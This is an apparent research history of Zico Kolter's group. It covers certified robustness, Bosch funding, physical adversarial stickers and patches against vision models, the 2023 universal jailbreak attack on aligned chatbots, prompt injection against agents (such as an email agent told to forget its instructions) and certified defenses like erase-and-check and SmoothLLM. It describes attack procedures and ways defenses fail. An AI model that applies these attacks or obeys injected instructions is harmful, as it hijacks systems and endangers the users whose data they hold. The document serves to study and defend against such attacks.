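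The learned set can also contain extreme changes. Wong and Kolter point out that low average error doesn't prevent the generator from producing a wildly different image at some latent vector inside the ball. They don't always consider this a defect, since a large rotation also changes many pixels. But at the full radius, some adversarial lighting changes cast dark shadows over the objects the network was supposed to label. A certificate that the prediction stays the same is undesirable if the altered image no longer shows what the label describes.

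An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows the same set of changes in every paper, but the changes allowed by a latent radius of 3.9 depend on the generator. When Wong and Kolter trained the CIFAR-10 generator on random pairs of original and corrupted images instead of always starting from the original, the radius needed to cover the validation set rose from 28 to 34. Two groups can therefore compare certified accuracies at a latent radius only if they use the same generator weights.

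## Bosch's funding and the physical attacks studied with its researchers

In 2019, the group published two attacks that work on real cameras instead of image files, one using a sticker on the lens and the other a printed sheet of paper. Frank Schmidt of Bosch co-wrote the paper on the sticker attack, less than a year after the company agreed to fund research at Carnegie Mellon and hired Kolter as its chief scientist for AI.

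### The agreement of June 2018

Bosch founded its Center for Artificial Intelligence in early 2017 to bring AI into its products and services. On June 27, 2018, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* that the center, which already had sites in Germany, California and India, would open a fourth in Pittsburgh. The company planned to have up to 20 AI experts there by the end of 2019. It would also provide more than $8 million for research at the university through 2023, or about $1.5 million a year.

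Kolter kept his faculty post and continued to teach. He would direct the projects Bosch paid for at the university and contribute to the company's own research.

Bosch gave two main reasons for the agreement. Christoph Peylo, the center's global head, wanted to develop "safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services". The company also needed more AI specialists than it could find, and hoped to help train them. It expected the research to benefit all four of its business sectors: mobility, consumer goods, industrial technology, and energy and buildings. The announcement mentions Kolter's work on provable resistance to attacks but does not specify how much of the money would go to robustness.

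Bosch and Carnegie Mellon also have a joint institute, which dates from 1990 and received a new $3 million gift from Bosch in 2022, according to the university's *A Deeper Commitment to Carnegie Bosch Institute*. The same source mentions a second professor with a role at Bosch, Anthony Rowe, who became the company's chief scientist for spatial computing in 2021.

### Who paid for the research

The group's work on certificates began before the agreement. A Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded Wong and Kolter's 2017 paper. The paper on larger certified networks first appeared six months later, in May 2018, a month before the announcement. Its co-authors included Schmidt and Metzen of Bosch's AI center in Renningen, Germany, and a later version lists Kolter at both Carnegie Mellon and Bosch.

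Bosch's funding is more explicit in the paper on randomized smoothing, where Cohen and colleagues state that a grant from the Bosch center supported Cohen. They too list Kolter at both institutions. In *Zico Kolter*, a biography for L4DC, a conference on machine learning and control, Kolter wrote that Bosch "generously provides funding for much of the research in my group".

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a smaller grant of $330,000 over three years for Kolter's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", as part of its program on potential risks from advanced AI. It recommended the same amount, for the same purpose, for David Wagner at Berkeley, who had helped break many of the early defenses. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting robustness research in general, not certificates in particular.

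### A sticker on the camera lens

Earlier physical attacks altered the object to be misclassified, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, instead put a transparent sticker printed with a few small dots on the camera lens. The dots are out of focus, so they appear in the picture as faint blurs that a viewer might take for dust. One sticker can make the classifier mislabel every object of a chosen kind that the camera sees.

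The optics severely limit the attacker, because a dot on the lens can only produce a smooth blur, while a digital attack can change each pixel separately. Printing a smaller dot does not help, because below a certain size the blur gets fainter without getting smaller.

Li and colleagues model each dot as a translucent spot that mixes its own color γ into the picture. A pixel value x at a distance ρ from the spot's center becomes

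$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\gamma,\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}\,e^{-(\rho^2/r^2)^{\beta}}$$

where α_max is the opacity at the center, r is the spot's radius and β controls how sharply it fades. They illustrate the model with an opacity of 0.3, a radius of 40 pixels and β = 1. Suppose all the values in a picture are 0.8 and the dot's color is 0.2 in every channel. The values at the center then fall to 0.62, a change of 46/255. The whole change has an ℓ2 length of about 16, more than four times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues could certify on ImageNet. Even one faint dot can therefore be far outside the norm balls used in certified defenses.

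Most settings of this formula describe spots that nobody could print. Li and colleagues therefore started from real dots and restricted the attack to what they had observed:

1. They printed a single dot and photographed the same scene with and without it. They then adjusted the formula until it reproduced the difference. After repeating this for 50 dots, they fixed the radius, opacity and fading.
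2. They chose the ten colors that most often caused errors when they placed one dot at random.
3. For each dot in turn, they tried every color at every point of a 45 by 45 grid, which makes 20,250 combinations. They kept the one that best moved the classifier from the correct class to the target class, averaged over many images of the object.
4. When further rounds brought no improvement, they fine-tuned the positions by gradient descent.

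They made the stickers with an office laser printer and tested them on a standard ResNet-50, whose weights they knew. In each of five tests, they filmed an object for 1,000 frames through a six-dot sticker, varying the angle and distance. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's target class in 52% of frames and the correct class in 27%. For example, it usually labeled a keyboard as a computer mouse and a stop sign as a guitar pick.

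The drop in accuracy is hard to measure because Li and colleagues give no results for the same scenes without a sticker, and a thousand frames of one object amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. The share of frames labeled as the target class is better evidence, because a random blur would rarely make the classifier choose one particular wrong class.

In a broader digital test with 50 pairs of classes, simulated six-dot stickers made the classifier predict the target class for 31% of ImageNet test images and lowered accuracy from 74% to 42%. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's summary comes from a digital test of one pair of classes with ten dots. Li and colleagues used only six dots on the real stickers to keep them inconspicuous. Without the physical limits, one simulated attack succeeded 83% of the time, but it needed nearly opaque spots in colors that a printer could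 not reproduce.

The attacker also needs access to the camera, which makes the attack less practical than placing something in front of it. Other researchers have still developed the idea further. *Adversarial Color Film*, described in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), puts a colored film between the lens and the object.

### A printed patch that hides other objects

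In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Earlier printed patches had to overlap the object they were meant to hide. Lee and Kolter's patch can make a detector miss objects elsewhere in the picture. They suggest that a sign on the sidewalk could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from a self-driving car, though they did not test this.

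The attack looks for one patch p that works on many images:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb E_{x,t}\Big[J\big(f(A(p,x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here A pastes the patch into an image x after a random change t to the patch's position, size, angle and brightness. The detector is f, the correct boxes and labels are y, and J is the loss. Lee and Kolter used PGD without requiring the patch to stay close to any original image. They limited only its size, to at most about 8% of the picture's area, and its pixel values, to the valid range.

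An earlier method, DPatch, trained its patch to make the detector report a single object at the patch's location. Lee and Kolter suspect that this worked poorly because a detector can report the patch and still find everything else. Their own loss rises most when the detector misses the real objects. DPatch also allowed pixel values outside the valid range, which no printer could reproduce.

They tested the patch on YOLOv3, a fast object detector, and scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which is out of 100 and rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. The score depends on the minimum confidence required to report an object.

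| Minimum confidence | No patch | DPatch, valid pixel values | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The paper's conclusion describes a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but those scores were measured at different confidence levels. At the same level, the score fell from 55.4 to 13.8. Some of that drop probably comes from the patch covering objects, since Lee and Kolter placed it at random. But they found that DPatch did only slightly better than a random picture, so covering objects cannot explain most of the drop.

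To test the patch physically, the researchers printed it on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections, including those of moving objects, but had less effect on objects farther away. It had to be larger when placed at the side of the picture, and it could not hide objects detected with very high confidence. They showed examples and a video but did not measure how often the printed patch worked.

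Later tests of other printed patches had mixed results. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues placed patches in desert scenes and tested detectors designed for aerial and satellite images. They found the patches "entirely ineffective" and concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated. *APRICOT* (2019) collected more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places and found that software could often flag them, including through anomaly detection that used no information about the particular attack. Lee and Kolter's patch may therefore be less dangerous outdoors than the digital scores suggest.

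### Bosch's influence on the research

The published work shows little sign that Bosch restricted the research. The group released its code for convex relaxation and randomized smoothing, including the trained smoothing models. Bosch researchers also helped publish the lens attack, even though the company's mobility business has an interest in reliable cameras. But that attack targeted a publicly available classifier, and Lee and Kolter targeted a publicly available detector, so neither paper exposed a weakness in a Bosch product.

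The agreement's structure is a better reason for concern. Kolter directed the sponsored projects at the university while also working for Bosch, so he had a say on both sides and could not negotiate with the company as an outsider, as a professor who only receives its money could. The announcement does not specify who would settle a conflict between his two roles, who would own the results, or whether Bosch could delay a paper. By 2022, Christopher Martin, a Bosch manager, ran the Pittsburgh AI lab's operations, which separated some of the company's management from Kolter's research.

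Bosch did not start the work on certificates, but it may have influenced which problems the group chose next. The lens attack is the most likely example, because all three of its authors list Bosch as an affiliation. Lee and Kolter, however, list only Carnegie Mellon and name no funder, so an interest in cameras is not by itself evidence of Bosch's influence. Published papers also don't record which projects the group dropped or never proposed.

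### Use in products and Kolter's later role

Neither the 2018 announcement nor the group's papers name a Bosch product that uses a certified method. Bosch could have used certified networks internally without announcing it, but the early networks' low accuracy on unaltered photographs was a good reason not to use them. Bosch does publicize some research that reaches the market. For example, it credits one of its researchers with leading the commercialization of SoundSee, a system that analyzes sounds.

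Kolter's role at Bosch outlasted the funding period announced in 2018. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) described him as "currently" Chief Expert at Bosch. Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*, a profile that includes news from July 2025, uses the same wording, though it may have been out of date. A September 2025 biography from Qualcomm (2025) said he "has served as" Chief Expert at Bosch and listed the position with a job he had already left. This suggests that the role had ended by then, but the biography gives no end date.

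## Why members of the group turned to attacking language models

In July 2023, Kolter, Fredrikson and four others published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that a program can find text that makes chatbots such as ChatGPT answer harmful requests they normally refuse. Since 2017, Kolter had mostly worked on defending image classifiers against attacks.

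Kolter has publicly explained part of this change, and we have to infer the rest from dates, author lists and affiliations. The best-supported reason is that companies were starting to build language models into systems that read text from strangers, where a successful attack could do real damage. Disappointment with image defenses probably contributed, but it does not explain why Kolter chose language models. Several students who had worked on image classifiers went on to other subjects.

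### Kolter's account in December 2023

Kolter gave the fullest explanation on December 9, 2023, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR AI. Kolter joked about being pulled back into adversarial attacks after years of working on them: "I thought I was finally out."

Much of the talk was about whether these attacks matter. Kolter granted that it is "just not that big a deal" if a chatbot explains how to hot-wire a car, because worse things are easy to find on the internet. He considered attacks more serious when the language model is part of a larger system that processes text from users and websites. An attacker can hide instructions in that text for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. Kolter compared this to running untrusted code, since a language model has no reliable way to separate data from commands.

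Kolter gave the example of Llama Guard, a language model Meta had just released to check whether conversations are safe. On the day of the release, his team got it to approve a dangerous request. He acknowledged that Meta had not designed it to withstand attacks, but found it odd to rely on a moderation tool that works only if people are open about what they are asking for.

Kolter had no solution. Researchers had tried to fix the same problem in computer vision for ten years, and he thought they had made little or no progress. Attackers can break filters as well as models, and adversarial training makes image classifiers much worse at their ordinary task. Defenses reduce performance so much that "no one makes that trade-off". Kolter suspected that OpenAI had recently faced the same choice. About two months earlier, the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, apparently because OpenAI had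 added a moderation step, which it then seemed to remove because it interfered with normal use. Kolter could not confirm this.

### Slow progress on images

The group's results largely support Kolter's view of the trade-off. At the usual radius, certified CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify many unaltered photographs and have improved little since 2018. Smoothing also protects large photographs poorly against small changes to every pixel.

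Kolter was judging defenses in general, however, and did not mention certificates in the talk. Others have viewed the certified work more favorably. In slides for a keynote at NIST, the US standards agency, Mądry listed Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation and Cohen and colleagues' smoothing among the research behind "a lot of progress". On the next slide, he asked whether this was the right way to approach robustness at all.

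Carlini's view in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* is closer to Kolter's. Carlini describes a defense published at a top computer security conference that had 92% accuracy on unaltered images. Changing one character in the attack's code cut the defense's accuracy under attack to 5%. This worried Carlini because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in adversarial machine learning.

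The timing casts doubt on the idea that Kolter left certification because progress had stalled. In 2022, only a year before the attack on chatbots, his work with Carlini, Rice and others on diffusion denoisers was still improving certificates for ImageNet, at least at small radii. Frustration with images also would not explain the choice of language models in particular, since it could have led to many other subjects, as it may have for some of the students.

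### Whether image attacks had too few victims

Another possible reason is that hardly anyone was attacking image classifiers in practice. The group's own physical attacks were only demonstrations. A researcher who wanted to prevent actual harm might reasonably have turned to other problems.

But Kolter argued against this view shortly before the group turned to attacking language models, in a February 2023 talk looking back on five years of adversarial machine learning. Researchers from Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems, were in the audience. According to Arthur's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), Kolter brought up a familiar argument that robustness should mean coping with new kinds of data and other things practitioners care about, instead of withstanding the worst case. Kolter then showed a picture of a pig that a classifier had labeled an airplane, and argued that if machines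 cannot recognize an object under attack, researchers should try to make sure they can. Arthur's researchers disagreed and asked whether we really want technology to mimic people that closely.

Five months before the chatbot attack, Kolter was still defending worst-case robustness as a goal in its own right, whether or not anyone was getting hurt. Language models also had few known victims in 2023, but people expected to use them differently from earlier models.

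### Language models in everyday use

In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), Kolter said that an AI system that reads and answers email would be useful, but that he could not use one because anyone could send it a message telling it to forget its instructions and mail out an acceptance letter. He called this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, the single obstacle to the widespread use of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

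Companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, Kolter said, because no one will use an agent that occasionally uploads a company's private financial statements to the internet. They had much less business reason to defend image classifiers that failed only under contrived attacks.

The argument about larger systems explains why the result matters, but it may not be why the researchers began the work. The 2023 attack targeted chatbots that refuse harmful requests, the case Kolter conceded was not very serious, and the argument came more than four months after publication.

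### Skills, students and funders

Four of the attack's six authors already had experience with adversarial examples in images. Kolter and Fredrikson led groups that worked on certificates. Zifan Wang had helped Fredrikson certify networks through their Lipschitz constants and had co-written the proof that cascades are unsound. Carlini had been breaking image defenses since 2016. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kolter and lead author Andy Zou compared the attack with earlier ones on vision models and discussed how hard it is to make models robust through adversarial training.

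These researchers could do the work quickly because of their experience, but they had been able to attack neural networks for years. They turned to language models because capable chatbots trained to refuse certain requests had become available, which gave an attacker a clear target. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months before the paper.

New students and collaborators may also have contributed to the change. Zou and Wang listed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as an affiliation on the paper. None of the students who wrote the main image papers with Kolter was an author. People concerned with AI safety may therefore have brought the topic with them, though the author list doesn't establish who proposed the project.

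The evidence that funders prompted the move is weaker. Open Philanthropy had already supported Kolter's work on adversarial robustness as a contribution to AI safety, so Kolter could qualify for such money without switching to language models. Bosch's role also did not change at the time. The biography for Kolter's 2023 workshop talk on the new attack, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, still lists Kolter's post at Bosch.

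Kolter also does not seem to have come to the subject through fears of AI escaping human control. In the 2025 fireside chat, Kolter sorted the dangers of AI into three stages: outsiders manipulating a user's AI system, users misusing AI themselves, and AI acting beyond human control. Kolter's academic work was mostly on the first two. A few years earlier, Kolter had found the third speculative, but by 2025 thought it needed more research.

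### Where the researchers went

Wong came closest to making the same move. Wong finished a dissertation on provable robustness in 2020, worked with Mądry at MIT, and joined the University of Pennsylvania faculty in 2022. In October 2023, three months after Kolter's paper, Wong and colleagues at Pennsylvania published an automated attack on chatbots, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, and a defense that adapts smoothing to text. Wong's quick turn to the same problem at another university suggests that the new chatbots influenced former members of the group more than anything particular to Carnegie Mellon did.

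Cohen had left robustness well before then. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kolter and three others showed that ordinary training often keeps lowering the loss at step sizes that should be too large to be stable under standard theory. Cohen has continued to study how training works. The paper also makes the remark about being "out" more believable, since Kolter was already spending time on other questions.

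Rosenfeld moved to studying data that differs from the training data for ordinary reasons rather than because of an attacker. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), which Rosenfeld wrote with Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, showed that a popular method for handling such differences can fail badly. Rosenfeld still looked for guarantees, and in 2023 co-wrote a paper on bounding a classifier's error on new kinds of data.

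Rice stayed with image robustness longer. In 2021, Rice, Kolter and two others proposed a measure of robustness that falls between accuracy on random changes and accuracy under the worst possible change, and in 2022 Rice worked on the diffusion denoisers. Maini, who had trained networks to resist attacks under several norms at once, did move to language models but worked on a different problem. *TOFU* (2024), written with Kolter and others, tests whether a language model can be made to forget particular facts.

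Kolter and Fredrikson soon turned Kolter's new work into a business, Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them and sells software to protect them. Kolter also chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. When OpenAI restructured in the fall of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's, though he would have the right to observe all of the for-profit board's meetings.

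### More hopeful about defenses

Less than a year after the December 2023 talk, Kolter sounded much more optimistic. The abstract of his October 2024 talk, *AI Safety and Robustness*, describes recent advances that had "substantially improved the practical robustness" of language models. As evidence, it cites a competition in which attackers tried for a month to break one deployed model and failed. That is a better test than most early image defenses had faced, but it does not prove that the model is robust. The abstract does not report how many people took part or how much the defense affected ordinary use.

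In the February 2025 fireside chat, Kolter said that nobody yet knew how to fix prompt injection, but that he saw a "very good line of sight" to more robust systems, citing results from Gray Swan and Anthropic.

Kolter's *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (2025), an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), had a similarly hopeful abstract. It names three lines of work that were making progress:

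- methods for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules
- safety pretraining, which addresses safety from the first stage of training
- methods to stop others from training a model on a developer's outputs without permission

The abstract does not claim a proof for any of them. Kolter's May 2025 Caltech talk, *Recent Advances in AI Safety and Robustness*, used nearly the same text.

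These statements can be reconciled with the earlier pessimism. In 2023, Kolter complained that defenses worked too poorly to justify the loss of performance. A defense can become worth using without solving the problem, especially if customers demand it. Still, Kolter now had a financial interest in defenses, and the strongest claims come from short abstracts.

### A grant to study why attacks transfer

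In February 2025, Kolter received a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, to investigate why attacks developed on one model often work on others, a question the 2023 attack had left unanswered. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, the program had $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The announcement does not give Kolter's share.

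In 2023 Kolter had discussed possible explanations for why the attacks worked on different models, but stressed that they were only hypotheses. One was that the models have similar architectures, which Kolter did not believe. Another was that some had learned from ChatGPT's output, but this could not explain success against unrelated models. Kolter favored the idea that the models train on much of the same text. That text may contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a model make predictions, so different models would learn to respond to them in the same way. Mądry had offered a similar explanation for images.

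Schmidt Sciences describes a more controlled approach, in which Kolter will train a collection of language models and measure how far attacks transfer among them. Outsiders know too little about the training data of commercial models to separate these explanations. The answer also matters for security, because so many people use the same few models. If attacks transfer easily, an attacker can develop one on a freely available model and use it against many others.

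### Kolter and Fredrikson in June 2026

In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space interview with Kolter and Fredrikson from June 22, 2026, Kolter said that provably preventing prompt injection is "a good goal" but that, as with bug-free software, "we're probably not going to get there", at least not soon. He expects people to use AI productively despite its vulnerabilities, as they do ordinary software.

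Gray Swan instead aims for a better balance between security and usefulness. Its filter, Cygnal, is a small model that checks what an agent reads and what it is about to do. Kolter said that such a filter adds little computation because it is much smaller than the agent's main model. If so, it would avoid much of the performance loss that made image defenses unattractive. But the interview includes no measurements of how often Cygnal blocks legitimate work, and Cygnal's makers have an interest in judging it favorably.

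Kolter also said that language models have become more robust because developers train them specifically to resist attacks, and that size alone does not make them more robust. Fredrikson pointed to a comparison of models in which scores on a hard science test barely correlated with how often prompt injection succeeded.

The Latent Space interview also covered current weaknesses. Gray Swan had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and attacks rarely succeeded in one coding environment. Fredrikson expected attacks to succeed much more often when a model controls a whole computer. Gray Swan had collected many examples of people using OpenClaw, an agent with that kind of access, and Gray Swan's automated attacker found a way to break every one.

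In another test, attackers could try either to phish people or to hijack AI agents doing the same tasks in a web browser. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60 to 70% of the time but hijacked a couple of the models only a handful of times. Kolter's picture of the pig had shown machines failing at something people find easy, and this result complicates that comparison. But Fredrikson cautioned against concluding that the models are safer, because even the best ones can still be fooled by some messages that no person would believe.

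The interviewer knew of no very large public breach caused by prompt injection. Fredrikson replied that companies do not always disclose such incidents and that some had caused real damage. The name Gray Swan refers to an unlikely but foreseeable event, and Kolter expects a major breach to be one.

Both researchers still see a place for more rigorous methods. Kolter hopes that AI agents can run enough experiments on neural networks to make the study of how they work a science, and said that the security problem will be solved "by fully understanding the models". Fredrikson, who worked on formally verified software before turning to AI, expects agents to make such software practical. Writing code that a program can prove secure may take a person 10 or 20 times as long as writing it in an ordinary language, but an agent could do the extra work. The proof would cover the finished code, but not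 how the agent itself responds to an attack.

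## What certificates can say about language models

Within three months of the July 2023 attack on chatbots, two groups published defenses with guarantees for language models. Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on the rest. SmoothLLM takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt, much as randomized smoothing does with images. Erase-and-check's proof is valid, but it covers only text added to a request that the filter already recognizes as harmful. Later tests contradicted the assumption about attacks that SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on.

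### Why image certificates do not carry over to text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, because they are separate symbols with nothing in between. A defender also has to leave an application's fixed instructions and formatting intact. The paper therefore proposes removing random tokens instead of adding noise.

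A small change to text is also hard to define. Adding "not" to a medical instruction reverses its meaning, while a rewording can change every word and keep the meaning. Attackers don't need to stay close to the original anyway, as Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr discuss in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the correct answer and the attack has failed. A dangerous answer from a language model is dangerous whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write.

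A language model's outputs are also harder to count as votes than an image classifier's, which fall into a few classes. Two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so voting requires a judge that sorts answers into harmful and harmless.

Nobody has an exact definition of "harmful" for the judge to apply. Early studies searched for stock phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes and can be attacked. A defense that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can also get a near-perfect score without being secure. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of building principled defenses under these conditions, and recommend narrower problems that researchers can state exactly. One of their examples is an attack of limited length, the kind of problem erase-and-check addresses.

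### Checking every shortened version of a prompt

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions, far too many to test. But the original request is still there at the start of the attacked prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, recover it by working backward:

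1. Run a safety filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original request. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags prompt P and 0 if it does not, and let E(P) be the same for erase-and-check. Then, for any addition a of up to d tokens,

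$$E(P+a)\;\ge\;F(P)$$

The proof assumes nothing about the filter or how the attacker chose the addition. To find the certified accuracy, Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on unaltered harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out from its training.

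The same idea works if the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, or scatter tokens throughout the request, but the filter has to check many more versions. If an attacker adds four tokens to a request of 16, about the average length in these tests, the prompt has 20 tokens. It contains 20 blocks of one token, 19 of two, 18 of three and 17 of four, so erasing each block in turn gives 74 shortened versions, and checking these and the full prompt takes 75 filter calls. For scattered tokens, the filter must check every way of erasing up to four of the 20 tokens, which takes 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 calls.

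| Where the attacker may add tokens | Calls for 4 added tokens | Calls for 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 5 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 75 | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6,196 | About 55 billion |

Guarding against six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt on one GPU. For an email of 1,000 tokens, ruling out even one inserted block of up to 20 tokens would need 19,811 classifier calls. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased from the end. Random checking still caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts they generated, but it provides no guarantee.

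Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. Erasing the last two words of "how do I kill a Linux process" leaves a prompt that a filter could easily flag. If a filter wrongly flagged one shortened version in a thousand, independently, erase-and-check would block 7% of safe prompts with 75 checks and nearly all of them with 6,196. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. With this filter, erase-and-check correctly labeled 98% of safe prompts when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, and 99% when erasing up to six scattered tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, it correctly labeled 97% when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, but accuracy fell faster when erasing blocks.

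A majority vote over the same versions, as in smoothing, would certify much less. With four tokens added at the end and up to four erased, four of the five versions still contain some of the attacker's text, and the filter might pass all four. Only the fifth, which is the original request, is certain to be flagged. Erase-and-check can act on that single vote because it guarantees only that additions cannot make a harmful prompt look safe. Additions may still make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to attack their own safe prompts, but if an agent reads other people's messages, an attacker might well want to block legitimate work.

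### Filter errors and reworded requests

Erase-and-check's certificate covers only the harmful requests that its filter catches when they haven't been attacked. Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful requests before any attack, so those have no guarantee. DistilBERT's perfect score comes from only 120 requests, so its true miss rate on similar ones could still be about 2.5%. Those requests also came from the same collection of blunt one-sentence demands as its training examples, and a filter may do worse on requests that sound different.

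An attacker can also reword the whole request, translate it, or split it into questions that look harmless individually. The original request then no longer appears inside the prompt, so erasing tokens cannot recover it. Replacing even one word puts a prompt outside the guarantee, although the filter may still catch it.

A better filter may not solve this if it has to be much faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some language models no significantly faster filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. These cryptographic puzzles hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which the model has time to do and the filter does not. The proof relies on a model constructed for this purpose, so it does not show that filters fail on the models people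 use today, but it rules out a small, fast filter that provably works for every model.

### SmoothLLM's vote and its assumption

The 2023 attack on chatbots appended a string of characters that looked like nonsense. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these strings are fragile. Changing a tenth of the characters often made the attack fail, so they designed a defense around random changes:

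1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q percent of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the language model and have a judge decide which answers are harmful.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. The chance α that a single copy is safe is then the chance that the random changes hit the string at least k times. With a majority vote, the whole defense succeeds with probability

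$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, and the attacker had added 95 of them. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the added part. If k is 8, one copy is safe 78% of the time, and a vote over ten copies is safe 99% of the time. If k is 10, one copy is safe only 39% of the time, and the vote lowers this to 34%, because voting helps only if most copies are safe.

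Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, and sampling provides its only input. SmoothLLM's formula, however, assumes that the language model will refuse once k characters have changed. Robey and colleagues call the result a certificate, but it does not prove that any given prompt is safe. It also does not apply to attacks that reword the request, because they add no string to break.

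In tests, SmoothLLM worked well against the attack it was designed for. With more than six copies of the prompt, it cut the attack's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open model, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. With two copies, the rate fell to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was much less effective on some models against an automated attack that rewords requests in ordinary language. It only halved that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

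Ten copies require ten times as many queries, and the random typos make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues described their results as the state of the art in a June 2024 revision of their paper, but as "improved robustness" in the 2025 journal version.

### Tests of the assumption and attempts to repair it

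Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They measured how often attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna still succeeded after k random changes to the added string. The success rate fell steadily but never reached zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, it roughly followed

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. They therefore replaced the old assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6.

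This is more realistic, but the curve is an average over many attacks, while the formula for the vote treats every attack as equally fragile. Suppose that 5% of attacks survive all changes and the rest never do. The average is still 5%, but every copy of a surviving attack succeeds, so voting does not help against it. An attacker could look for those attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and they concede that their curves may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the two seven-billion-parameter models they tested.

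Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tried a stronger attack that targets the model and its defense together. On three open models, nearly all the defenses without randomness refused none of 50 harmful requests. SmoothLLM, which uses randomness, still refused 62 to 68%. Chen and colleagues doubt that this reflects real robustness, because randomness can keep an attack from finding harmful prompts that exist. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem with image defenses in 2018.

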